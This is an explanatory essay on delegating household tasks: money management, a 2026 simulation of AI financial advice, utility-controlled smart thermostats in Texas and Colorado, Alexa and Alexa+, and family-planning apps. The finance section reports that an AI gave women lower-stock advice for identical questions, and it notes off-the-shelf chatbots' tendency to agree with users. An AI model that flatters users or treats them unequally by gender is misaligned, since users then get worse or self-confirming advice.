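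Women probably face this more often than men. Eisenberg cites a survey in which men made all the financial decisions in 37% of married households and women in 6%. Women also tend to live longer. But a widow can understand finance well and still have money troubles. In *Gender Differences in Widowhood in the Short Run and Long Run*, Streeter (2019) found that American widows had 22% less income than comparable widowers and were nine percentage points more likely to fall into poverty. Streeter suggests that survivors' pensions do not necessarily protect widows.

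Spouses may also learn about money from each other. Li (2020) suggests this in *Financial Literacy in the Family Context*, which studied 1,220 older Americans and found that those with a college-educated spouse were more likely to be financially literate. People also tend to marry others like themselves, which could account for some of the association.

Tharp argues that a partner who delegates the finances needs a plan for getting help more than financial knowledge. For a couple aged 25, he puts the chance of dying before 50 at about 3.8% for the man and 2.3% for the woman, and insurance can cover much of the financial risk. This is a good argument against making both partners study investment funds, but a partner who knows very little may be unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

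### Asking an AI for financial advice

Someone left in charge of the money can now describe their situation to an AI model and ask what to do. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, tested how good this advice would be if people followed it for a lifetime. They asked 1,000 American adults to each write three messages to an AI: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They kept the 952 sets that met their standards. One 25-year-old earning about $75,000 wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings.

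The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death or age 90. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The simulation gave each person the messages of a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
2. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment.
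4. The simulation drew that year's changes in pay, employment and investment returns, and the results became the starting point for the next year.

The advice was much better than what people were doing. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in savings. In the simulation, almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly everyone invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds. The results were similar with a Google model and a newer OpenAI model.

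That comparison favors the AI, because the simulated people followed its advice every year for decades. When the researchers applied one round of advice to respondents' actual finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. They also stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, which people who receive it may well ignore.

The advice was also too cautious about spending. To measure this, Choukhmane and colleagues fitted a standard economic model to it. The model includes a number, β, for how much a person values enjoyment next year relative to the same enjoyment today. Most people are a little impatient, so β is normally just below 1. The best fit to the AI's advice was 1.034, which would describe someone who prefers to enjoy things later. More than 98% of the withdrawals the AI recommended in retirement were 4% of savings or less, so a retired woman with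 $500,000 would usually take out no more than $20,000 a year. When simulated people lost their jobs, the AI had them cut their spending by about half, in line with their income, although many had savings for that situation. In the advice's defence, the researchers suggest that people tend to fall short of savings targets, so a target that is too high may produce about the right result.

The researchers fixed some of this with an "academic prompt" that gave the AI all the relevant facts, stated assumptions about investment returns and taxes, and told it to act as a professional trained in planning over a lifetime. The estimate of β fell to 0.99, and spending dropped less after a job loss. But the AI still rarely told people to rebalance by selling some stocks after a rise to return to their intended mix.

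### Who gets the worse advice

To test whether some people's questions led to worse results, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time. They kept income, job losses and market returns the same, so any difference in the results could come only from the messages and the AI's answers.

| Whose messages | Difference in average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
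| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 lower | 1.64 percentage points less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower | Lower recommended saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower | 2.94 percentage points less in stocks |

The researchers did not measure how vague people's questions were, so their results don't show that vague questions cost people money. The least financially literate respondents did write less than the most literate, averaging 89 words compared with 99, and they mentioned numbers less often. Women, however, wrote slightly more than men. They more often brought up debt and safe places for savings, while men more often discussed stocks and investment strategies, and the AI's answers differed accordingly.

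The AI also gave women different advice when their questions were the same. The researchers took the messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year, the AI recommended a share of diversified stocks that was 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman had written the message, regardless of the gender stated. Adding "I am a woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points. Learning more about investing might help a woman reduce the larger part of that gap, but the rest came from the AI's response to her gender.

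Advice that leads to lower wealth at 60 is not necessarily worse. Stocks earn more on average partly because they can fall sharply, and people who dislike that risk may be right to hold fewer. The AI even advised the less literate group to save slightly more than the others. The group without AI experience is the clearest case of a disadvantage, because the AI advised them to save less. But the AI generally recommended more saving than the economic model could justify, so even this group may not have been worse off.

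Any one answer also depends a lot on chance. When the researchers asked the AI the same question five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), about four times the gap between the two literacy groups. Over many years the random variation tends to even out, while a consistent difference between groups adds up.

### A possible loop

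These findings and the research on couples suggest a loop. A person who lets an assistant look after their money learns less about it, so they ask less-informed questions and get worse advice. Because they know less, they are also less likely to notice that the advice is worse, so they keep delegating and learn even less.

This loop is an inference. The evidence that relying on someone reduces learning comes from couples, and the evidence that less knowledgeable people get different advice comes from comparing people at a single point in time. Neither group of researchers followed assistant users for years to see whether their knowledge fell or their questions got worse.

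If the loop exists, it would probably be slow, judging by the amounts in the simulation. The literacy gap came to 4.1% of wealth after 38 years, so it widened by about 0.1 percentage points a year. On savings of $200,000, that is around $200 a year, much less than the stock market can add or remove in an ordinary week. Such a small change does less harm, but nobody would notice it in their own accounts, which makes the loop harder to break. Most people in either literacy group would still be better off following the advice than carrying on as they were, at least by the standards of the economic model.

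The results for experienced users do not fit the loop well. If using AI for financial advice made people worse at asking for it, one might expect their messages to lead to less wealth, but they led to more. People who are good at asking may be keener to use AI. Experienced users may also have learned from practice, in which case using an assistant could improve a person's questions even if their knowledge of finance did not improve.

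Companies could also weaken the loop by building most of the academic prompt into the product, so users don't have to write it themselves. An assistant linked to a user's accounts, as ChatGPT can be, can look up balances the user forgets to mention, but balances don't show what the user wants the money for. Choukhmane and colleagues expect that differences in what people ask will continue to limit the advice they get, even as the models improve.

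### How an assistant differs from a spouse

When one partner handles the money, that partner still has the knowledge the other doesn't acquire, and the couple may know more between them than if they had shared the job. If both leave it to an assistant, neither may be able to tell whether their pension contributions are sensible. In this respect, delegating to AI could be worse than the delegation between partners that Ward and Lynch studied.

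A spouse who handles the money also shares the consequences. If they pick a bad mortgage, they have to live with the repayments too, so they have a reason to be careful even if nobody checks. An assistant bears none of the loss, and the company that runs it may lose only a customer. However, someone who relies on an assistant is less likely to have to take over all the finances during a bereavement or divorce, because the assistant would still be available.

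The best argument for the assistant is that it can explain itself at any hour, as often as the user likes, without getting impatient. People may also be more open with it. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, describes research in which people were reluctant to tell a human adviser about frivolous spending, which an adviser needs to know about. But in Ward and Lynch's study, the partners who most needed the expert information were the least likely to read it, so the partners who most need the assistant's explanations may not ask for them.

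An assistant would probably have to be designed to teach. Zaino reports that in an experiment by Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross, a chatbot built to challenge people's mistaken beliefs about money produced a significant and lasting change in those beliefs. An off-the-shelf chatbot did no better than a text box prompting people to reflect on why they held the belief, which So attributes partly to such chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

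Lynch thinks that people mostly learn about money by managing it. In Financial Planning's *How advisors can help couples avoid a super risky financial behavior*, he says that even long courses in financial education have no significant effect after a delay. An assistant has an advantage over a course because it is available when the user is making a decision. It could show the user two car loans and ask which is cheaper before giving its own answer. This would take a few minutes that the user had hoped to save, so it makes more sense for a car loan than for the weekly shopping.

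## Smart thermostats that energy companies can adjust

A smart thermostat heats and cools a home on a schedule, and its owner can change the temperature from a phone. People buy one for comfort or to cut their bills. In many American homes, the electricity company can also operate the thermostat because someone in the household gave permission months or years earlier. The effects of poor savings advice may take decades to show, but people can feel a hot house within the hour, so one might expect households to keep better track of this kind of delegation.

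### How demand response works

On the hottest afternoons, air conditioners can push demand for electricity close to the limit of what power plants can supply. Demand response means getting customers to use less at those times instead of generating more. As Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, explains, companies have adjusted thermostats remotely for at least two decades, at first by radio pager and now over the internet. A typical programme has five steps:

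1. Enrolment. The customer sees an offer in the thermostat's app or in an email, and accepts the terms on a screen.
2. Reward. The customer gets a payment for joining, often with a smaller one each year, or entries in a prize draw.
3. Signal. When the utility expects a peak, it notifies the company that manages the thermostats, which sends a new setting to every enrolled home.
4. Temperature change. The thermostat may first cool the house a little more than usual. It then raises its target by up to 4°F for a few hours, so the air conditioner runs less.
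5. Override. A customer who is too hot changes the temperature back and drops out of that event.

Enrolling gives the company a standing permission, so a customer who does nothing takes part in each event.

### Texas, June 2021

In mid-June 2021 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, asked residents to set their thermostats to 78°F. Some people found that their settings had already been changed. KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'* describes a mother and her daughters in Deer Park, near Houston, who woke from a nap in a house that had reached 78°F. One of the daughters was three months old. The mother then got a phone alert about a three-hour "energy saving event". The thermostat had come with a home security package a few years before. Her husband, Brandon English, unenrolled it as soon as he found out.

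The event was probably a test. In KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021), the utility CenterPoint Energy says it runs a test twice a year and ran one from 2 to 5 p.m. that Wednesday, the day the English family woke up hot. CenterPoint notified a company called EnergyHub, which adjusted the thermostats of customers in its Smart Savers Texas programme.

Those customers had agreed to broad terms. EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* from 2021, for owners of Lux thermostats, let the company raise the temperature on weekdays between 1 and 7 p.m., and at any hour for tests or emergencies. EnergyHub expected up to eight events a summer but set no limit. It could adjust a thermostat even if the owner had put it on "hold", and it could re-enrol members each year under whatever terms then applied. Members could opt out of any event or leave the program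 at any time.

In return, members got a chance to win a single $5,000 prize. EnergyHub gave them one entry for each event they completed, up to eight, so anyone who overrode an event lost that entry. If 10,000 households took full part (an invented number), the average winnings would be 50 cents each. EnergyHub itself received between $12 and $40 for each kilowatt of reduced demand. San Antonio's utility, CPS Energy, told Mulder it can save 128 megawatts by adjusting 150,000 thermostats, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. At that rate, EnergyHub would receive $10 to $34 per household. EnergyHub had costs to cover, and members might also save a little on their bills, but CPS Energy gave its own customers $85 for enrolling.

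The Fox News host Tucker Carlson said that power companies had raised the temperature in people's homes without permission. Mulder rated this false, because customers have to accept the terms in an app and then receive emails about their application. FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* also told viewers in Dallas that they had given permission, though they might not remember it. That is probably right, but Mulder could not establish why the English family didn't know they had given it. They may have forgotten, one of them may have accepted the offer without telling the other, or somebody may have tapped through it while setting up the alarm.

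They could have overridden the change, but they were asleep. Karen Rogers, a Galveston resident, traced the heat in her home to an entry in the thermostat's activity log. She also doubted that the event had saved anything, because her air conditioner then had to work harder to cool the house again. She may be right about her total electricity use, but demand response can still help the grid by moving some of that use to a time when electricity is less scarce.

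A year later, KPRC 2 (2022) asked CenterPoint, ERCOT and several electricity providers how many people had given this permission, and none would give a total.

### Colorado, August 2022

Customers in Texas could reverse the change if they noticed it, but on August 30, 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado were locked out of their thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use, and that Xcel kept control of the thermostats for hours. Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's house, found the temperature stuck at 78 or 79°F. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F.

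Xcel said all the affected customers had joined its AC Rewards programme, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. Members could normally opt out of an event, but Boston 25 News reported an exception for rare system emergencies, and TheBlaze quoted Xcel's programme page on events that customers could not override. Xcel had therefore disclosed that it might lock thermostats, but Talarico said he had no idea it could.

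Xcel had never used the lock in the programme's six years, and in the summer of 2020 alone it had called 15 ordinary events, all of which members could override. Someone who had done so several times would naturally assume that they always could, although overriding ordinary events was no evidence that they could override an emergency one.

Many members didn't notice the ordinary events either. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of the 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse, which surveyed members on days when Xcel had called an event. Only 44% knew about it. On a day with no event, 13 of the 83 members surveyed thought there had been one. If members who hadn't noticed a real event were as likely to think there had been one, only about a third of the first group had noticed.

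Xcel caused some of this. Its website mentioned email notices of events, and 40% of newly enrolled members expected them, but the company sent none that year. Members who had eco+, software from the thermostat maker ecobee that makes its own adjustments, couldn't tell whether eco+ or Xcel had changed the temperature. In April 2022, four months before it locked the thermostats, Xcel promised better communication about events.

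In a follow-up, Denver7 reported that Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley had paid $99 for a technician to look at an air conditioner that wasn't broken. She had not joined AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had signed up for Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that turns air conditioners off and on in cycles, and it didn't occur to her that this was the cause. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said he had never joined AC Rewards or received any money from it, but Xcel had locked his thermostat anyway. Xcel responded that customers in these programmes sign up voluntarily. That doesn't explain Nunley's case, and he said that a supervisor who was supposed to call him back never did.

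One person's agreement also affects everyone else in the house. The thermostat's owner may have weighed $25 a year against some warm afternoons, but a partner, lodger or baby feels the heat too.

### What people do when they can override

The best evidence that people keep control of their thermostats comes from a study designed to measure energy savings. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 1,385 California households that had volunteered in 2012 and 2013. The researchers randomly chose about half to be offered a free, professionally installed smart thermostat, while the rest kept their old one. They compared the two groups' energy use over 18 months and adjusted their estimates because only about 73% of the households offered a smart thermostat ended up with one.

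The thermostats had no statistically significant effect on electricity use, which fell by 0.09%, or gas use, which rose by 1.7%. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4% on gas. The gas result rules out the predicted 4% saving. The electricity result has a margin of error of nearly 4% in either direction, so a 1.3% saving is still possible.

The researchers looked for an explanation in almost four million records from 372 of the thermostats. Most owners set a schedule on the day of installation, and the typical schedule was about as frugal as the US Department of Energy recommends. But owners overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The engineers had assumed people would stick to their schedules.

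Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than those without a smart thermostat. Gas use was about 32% higher among the tenth of households that made the most overrides. Brandon and colleagues caution that scheduling and overriding may not have caused these differences, since people who program a thermostat carefully may also be careful with energy in other ways. Still, the pattern fits their view that the overrides cancelled the savings.

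This is a loss for the household only if it wanted the savings more than the comfort. Many people evidently planned to save energy, felt cold, and changed their minds. They kept more control over the temperature than people with automatic bill payments often keep over their spending, probably because temperature is easier to check. A person can feel that a room is cold without looking anything up, and correcting it takes one tap.

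However, these people were overriding schedules they had set themselves, so they knew what the thermostat was doing and why. The records also cover only the first months after installation, so they can't show whether people were still intervening three years later. In Guidehouse's survey, where the utility made the changes, 44% of the members who knew about an event said they had opted out of it. Because most members didn't know about an event, only 20% of all members said they had opted out.

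### Voluntary, paid and useful to the grid

Xcel's vice president Emmett Romine responded to the complaints in 2022 by saying that customers had chosen to join because of the incentives, and that the programme "helps everybody". Much of his response holds up. Guidehouse found that about 90% of members expected to stay, and only about 4% left each year. Nearly half had joined partly to relieve pressure on the grid. Members' low awareness of events also counts in the programme's favour, since a temperature change they didn't notice can't have bothered them much.

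In a summer with 15 events, the $25 payment works out at $1.67 for each event of four or six hours. That seems fair if the house warms by a few degrees while everyone is at work, but less fair if someone is home all day.

How voluntary a programme is depends on how people enter it. Guidehouse reported that some utilities automatically enrol customers who buy a thermostat from the utility's online shop unless they untick a box. Guidehouse listed this among the features that make enrolment effective, but it will also produce more members who don't remember agreeing.

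The benefit to the grid is the strongest argument for letting utilities adjust thermostats, and it explains why they want to. Brandon and colleagues studied 18 days when California's Pacific Gas and Electric asked customers to save power, and found that homes with smart thermostats used about 0.12 kilowatts less in the peak hours than homes without them. CPS Energy in San Antonio gives a figure about seven times as large for thermostats it adjusts remotely. The true difference between the two approaches could be smaller, because San Antonio has a different climate and the California homes without smart thermostats may also have cut back. Even so, as with workplace pensions, making a change by default is likely to achieve more than asking people to make it.

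Taking away the override is harder to justify. At San Antonio's rate per thermostat, the 22,000 locked customers saved about 19 megawatts in total. If 20% of them would otherwise have opted out, as in 2020, the lock accounted for a little under 4 of those megawatts. More people would probably have opted out on such a hot day, so the lock may have saved more. Each member is most comfortable if they override while everyone else puts up with the heat, but if enough members override, a blackout could leave everyone without air conditioning. A lock is therefore defensible as a last resort if members know about it beforehand, so that a family with a three-month-old baby, for example, can leave the programme before the first heatwave.

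### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

Besides adjusting thermostats remotely, utilities still ask customers to change the settings themselves. On August 7, 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher until 10 p.m., close to the temperature at which Talarico's had been locked.

AC Rewards still pays $100 for joining and $25 a year in Colorado. In August 2026, the enrolment page run by EnergyHub promised members "complete control" and the right to opt out of any event at any time, and it listed no exception for emergencies. If Xcel honours that promise in the next emergency, members will have regained the control they lost in 2022. In a 2024 version of its offer to Xcel customers with Nest thermostats, Google also said they would always remain in control, but added that Xcel might call "critical" events at any hour. Customers would do well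 to check whether the full terms allow their thermostats to be locked.

EnergyHub's terms for San Antonio (2026) allow adjustments to a thermostat on hold, but let members opt out of current and future events. A Google agreement for its Rush Hour Rewards programme automatically enrols any further Nest thermostats at the same address. Someone who agreed to let a utility adjust the living-room thermostat could later buy one for the bedroom and have the permission cover it too, though they could still override the adjustments.

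The Texas programme, now called Power Savers Texas, has grown in a similar way. The 2021 terms for Lux thermostats described a season from May to September, while the current terms, also titled *Program Terms and Conditions*, have summer and winter seasons that together fill the year. The 2021 terms also allowed EnergyHub to change them by email and treat continued membership as acceptance, so a customer who joined for the summer could have ended up in a year-round programme by missing one message. The reward is still a $5,000 prize draw, but members can now choose which events they take part in, according to EnergyHub's *Power Savers Texas FAQ*.

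## Alexa and the assistants that organise family life

An energy company's thermostat programme covers one device, while Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, can control the thermostat, the lights, the locks, the shopping account and the family calendar. When Amazon released the first Echo speaker in 2014, people mostly used Alexa to play music, set timers and check the weather, and it acted only when somebody gave it a command.

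Amazon (2025) reports more than 600 million Alexa devices in an article, updated in July 2026, about Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant. Amazon (2026) adds that people talk to Alexa+ two to three times more and ask it to do more complex things.

### From commands to hunches

From early on, some owners wanted to restrict Alexa's shopping. Fortune (2017) explained how to switch off voice purchases or require a four-digit code for them. The code was optional then and still is.

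In shopping, Alexa waited for someone to speak, but in 2018 Amazon introduced "Hunches", which Alexa starts itself. A hunch is a guess, based on how a household normally uses its devices, that something needs doing, such as switching off a light after everyone has gone to bed. At first, the user had to approve each action by voice or by tapping a notification, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*. In December 2020 Amazon made that approval optional. Grossman (2020), in *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask*, told device makers that customers could choose to let Alexa turn off lights or adjust the thermostat when it had a hunch that they were out or asleep.

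Grossman also told thermostat makers to show customers whether Alexa or the thermostat's own schedule was in control. Some of Xcel's members in Colorado would have benefited from similar information.

In 2020 a customer had to opt in before Alexa acted on a hunch. In 2026 the default is less clear, because Amazon's own pages are hard to reconcile. *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* state that Hunches, "including some Automatic Actions", are on by default. But according to *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*, users set up automatic actions themselves, and *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches* describes a separate switch for the thermostat. "Some" may refer to automatic grouping, a harmless feature that sorts devices into groups and is on from the start, but the only example in the FAQs is turning off the lights when the user is away. Customers have to check the app to find out what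 Alexa will do unasked. The stakes are low, since the most likely mistake is that the lights go off while someone is home.

Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, can take on much bigger jobs. In Amazon's example of a user who needs an oven fixed, Alexa+ finds a repairer through the website Thumbtack, logs in, arranges the repair and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". Most households would do well to supervise the process, since a repair can cost several hundred dollars and reading a quote takes a minute. Alexa+ also makes suggestions, such as leaving early because of traffic or buying a gift that has gone on sale. The gift suggestion may save the customer money, but it also makes a sale for Amazon.

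Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month but is free for Amazon Prime members. Ticong (2026) reported in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* that Amazon was switching some members over automatically, and that people complained on Reddit about consent and the opt-out controls.

Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make a second request without repeating the word "Alexa". If they later leave Alexa+, the mode stays on unless they have turned it off. Amazon warns that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. Presumably, some Prime members got, without choosing to, a new assistant and a speaker that listens for slightly longer.

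### What Alexa can buy

Voice purchasing is on by default, and orders use the account's usual card and address. In the app, the account holder can turn it off, require a spoken code or limit it to voices that Alexa recognises. The voice limit does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, films and Alexa "skills" (add-on apps), according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*.

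Children are quite likely to want to buy digital content. A parent writing for Tom's Guide, whose children had bought an "extreme fart extension", recommends the spoken code, which covers every purchase. Amazon normally treats sales of digital content as final but refunds accidental purchases made through Alexa if the customer asks within seven days. A parent who only finds out from a monthly card statement will be too late to request a refund for about three-quarters of the month's purchases. For skills made for children, Amazon requires a parent to approve each voice purchase unless they change the setting.

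Amazon also has an assistant called Alexa for Shopping in its shopping app and website. Amazon lists more than 100 things the assistant can do, from skipping a delivery to tracking a refund. A customer can ask it to restock pet food or find healthy snacks for the children every month. For these "Scheduled Actions", the assistant chooses products and puts them in the cart, and the customer checks out. The customer still approves the purchase, but only after Amazon has narrowed the whole shop down to a few items.

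The assistant can also buy an item without asking again when the price falls to a target. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes the feature under the assistant's earlier name, Rufus. The customer has to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, the assistant then checks the price every 30 minutes for up to six months and notifies the customer when it places the order. The customer has 24 hours to cancel.

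One tick can therefore authorise about 8,800 price checks, and by the fourth month the customer may well have bought headphones somewhere else. Still, this standing permission is better than most subscriptions because it expires and covers one product at a price the customer chose. The customer also gets a notice and time to cancel, so it works badly only for people who ignore their notifications.

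### What Amazon records

An Echo normally sends audio to Amazon only after detecting its "wake word", usually "Alexa". A light shows when it is recording, and a button on the device cuts power to the microphones. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that users can review and delete recordings, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save any. If they save none, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Amazon staff also review what the company calls an extremely small sample of interactions.

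If the user chooses none of these, Alexa keeps the recordings. In the *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, the US government objected that Alexa's default settings still saved recordings indefinitely. The case was mainly about children. The Department of Justice announced that Amazon had agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. Amazon replied that one reason it kept children's recordings until parents deleted them was to let parents see how their children used Alexa.

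When a family chooses not to save Alexa recordings, Amazon also deletes the household's voice IDs, which the family might not expect. Voice IDs are the models that let Alexa tell one person from another. Without them, Alexa can't limit shopping to recognised voices or apply a child's settings when it hears the child speak. The family therefore has to choose between this privacy setting and these voice-based controls, although it can still set a purchase code or put a whole device into children's mode.

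A few Echo models once had a setting that processed speech on the device and sent Amazon no audio. Amazon withdrew it on March 28, 2025, and told customers in an email quoted by Gizmodo that its generative AI features needed the cloud. The Independent reports that about 0.03% of Echo users had turned the setting on. That suggests few people missed it, although most owners had a model that didn't offer it.

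### When the devices get it wrong

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that her Echo had recorded a private conversation at home and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The employee phoned and told them to unplug their devices. Amazon gave this explanation:

1. The Echo mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa".
2. Alexa interpreted something else the couple said as "send message".
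3. It asked aloud who the message was for, and matched the next words it heard to a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether the name was right, and heard more of the conversation as "right".

Alexa had an approval step, but the people who gave approval didn't know they were doing so. The woman said she had heard no warning. The light on the Echo would have shown that it was recording if either of them had looked, but they would have had only seconds to stop it. They could not take the message back once it was sent, and users still can't remove a sent message from the recipient's conversation list, according to Amazon's FAQs.

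Amazon called the incident extremely rare, which is plausible, since several mistakes had to happen in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that after a false wake each of the three later mistakes has a one in a hundred chance. Then only one false wake in a million sends a message. But if 50 million speakers each wake by mistake once a week, they would still send about 2,600 such messages a year. In Follow Up Mode, Alexa keeps listening for a short time after each request, so during that time a message could be sent without a false wake.

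The other well-known incident happened in November 2017 in Pinneberg, near Hamburg. An Echo began playing loud music at about 2 a.m. while its owner, Oliver Haberstroh, was out. His neighbours called the police, who had a locksmith open the door and then unplugged the speaker. Haberstroh came home to a changed lock and a bill. Amazon said that Alexa had worked correctly and that the command had come from another company's music app on his phone, but it still offered to pay the bill.

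Haberstroh could probably have stopped the music from his phone if he had known about it. His neighbours knew but could not control the speaker. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which analyses a much larger set of incidents, also includes cases of harm to people who had never used the system.

In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that contractors who checked the answers given by Siri, Apple's assistant, regularly heard private conversations it had recorded by mistake. Users sued, and Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle the case without admitting liability. The settlement became public in January 2025. Owners could claim up to $20 per device, for up to five devices, if they swore that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation.

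Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. A user might have noticed Siri waking up and cancelled it, but could not have seen a contractor listening to the recording weeks later. Apple suspended the checks after the report and resumed them only with recordings from users who opted in. That change probably matters more for users' privacy than a $20 payment.

### Living with someone else's settings

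The Amazon account holder controls almost all of Alexa's settings, but Amazon makes Alexa+ available to the whole household. In *"We Just Use What They Give Us"*, Koshy and colleagues (2021) studied "passenger users", who live with home devices that someone else chose and configured. They call the people who choose and configure the devices "pilot users", and earlier research had mostly concentrated on them. The distinction matters for convenience creep because a pilot may think carefully before delegating something, while passengers experience the same change without having decided on it.

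Someone may let another household member run the smart home because they don't care about the lighting, which suits everybody. It is more of a problem when the person running it can watch the others. Alexa's Smart Home Device History shows the account holder up to 30 days of device activity, and Amazon recommends it for understanding how "members of your household" use their devices. An optional feature called Drop In lets people with permission open an audio link to an Echo without anyone answering. The Echo alerts people in the room with a tone and a light. Anyone there can also press a button to turn off the microphone, which is perhaps the most useful control for people who don't run the system.

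Pilots can lose some privacy too. Anyone who uses the device may be able to access notes that a person has asked Alexa+ to remember. Amazon also says that conversations with an Echo inform Alexa for Shopping's recommendations, and vice versa. If a man asks the kitchen speaker about engagement rings, his partner may then see rings recommended on their shared account.

Guests and workers have even less say over a home's smart devices than the people who live there. For *"I would have to evaluate their objections"*, Cobb and colleagues (2021) ran five focus groups and then surveyed 386 American adults about encountering other people's devices. People who owned no devices were often uncomfortable imagining them in their own homes, but they worried less about devices in homes where they might work. Many thought owners and visitors should discuss the devices and agree on an arrangement. That is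 reasonable between friends, but a cleaner may not want to ask a client to unplug a speaker.

In *You, Me, and IoT*, Apthorpe and colleagues (2022) used 13 interviews and a survey of 508 people to study how connected devices affect relationships. Some people said the devices made the household easier to manage or helped them feel closer to each other, while others described mistrust, surveillance and arguments over how to use the devices.

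Children use Alexa with settings their parents choose, and those settings can fail. A parent can create a voice ID for a child so that Alexa applies parental controls when it hears that child speak. If Alexa doesn't recognise the voice, it applies no parental controls. Parents who want to be certain can put the whole device into children's mode, but that mode then applies to the adults too.

### Assistants for meals and school calendars

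Since 2025, families have also been using AI to plan meals and schedules. Axios' *AI moves into family life*, published in July 2026, cites a hospital survey in which 81% of parents had used AI to help with parenting tasks. That figure could include parents who used it only once, for example to ask a chatbot about a rash. Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive, is at the other extreme. Her AI agents buy groceries, help run her children's homeschooling and handle legal and financial paperwork.

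Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios that "if one person chooses to engage with AI," it "affects everyone in the household." The psychologist Anne Maheux warned against broad claims because so much depends on the details. For example, a device that everyone uses in the kitchen differs from a chatbot that a child uses alone in a bedroom.

The Inquirer's *Tired of meal planning or nagging your spouse?* describes two apps in more detail. More than 50,000 families use the first, Ollie, which suggests recipes and can send the shopping list to a grocery delivery service. Brit Kwait, a vegan mother of three in Chicago, tells it each week what her local shop has on sale, and it suggests meals for a family of picky vegetarians. She estimates that it saves her as much as five hours a week. Ollie costs new customers $9.99 a month, which is about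 46 cents per hour saved at five hours a week, or about $2.30 at one hour a week.

Courtney Johnson, a researcher in San Antonio, and her husband used to text each other every day about dinner, which often started an argument. Now they look over Ollie's meal suggestions together once a week. They have handed over thinking up meals but still choose what to eat, and they do so at a quiet moment rather than at six in the evening.

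The other app, Maple, turns uploaded calendars into events and assigns household tasks. Danielle Lovell, a technology executive in Vancouver who cares for ageing parents, says it reminds her of things like a dress-up day at her daughter's school and helps her schedule medical appointments. But Maple's chief executive, Michael Perry, doesn't encourage users to put medical data into the app, which isn't encrypted. Even without medical records, an appointment at a cancer clinic suggests that someone in the family may have cancer.

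Amazon also wants its assistant to do this work. Parents can forward school emails to Alexa+ and ask it to put every early dismissal in the calendar. According to Fortune (2025), Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told an audience that dinner and pet chores were "classic" fights in his house. He had once asked Alexa which restaurants his youngest daughter had suggested, and they went to the sushi place she wanted to try. Panay was promoting his own product, but in his story the daughter, a passenger user, got what she wanted.

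The companies expect to take over more tasks. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm has put $5 million into Ollie, told The Inquirer that such apps would start by finding deals and "over time, do more and more of your tasks". This is very close to convenience creep, and Khosla regards it as a good business.

### Who does the thinking

The sociologist Allison Daminger's *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019) helps clarify what these apps take over. Drawing on 70 interviews with members of 35 couples, she divided the mental work of running a home into four stages: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them, and monitoring the results. For dinner, that means realising nothing is planned for Thursday, thinking of meals the children will eat, choosing one, and making sure someone has bought the ingredients. Women in her study did more of this work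 overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring, while men and women took part about equally in the deciding.

Ollie mainly takes over the second stage. Kwait still has to remember to type in the week's offers and see that the meals get made, so she keeps the parts of the work that fell most heavily on women in the couples Daminger studied. Maple's reminders take over some of the anticipating, and an Alexa Scheduled Action that restocks detergent takes over a little more. But somebody still has to upload the right calendar or forward the school's email, and notice when the app gets a date wrong.

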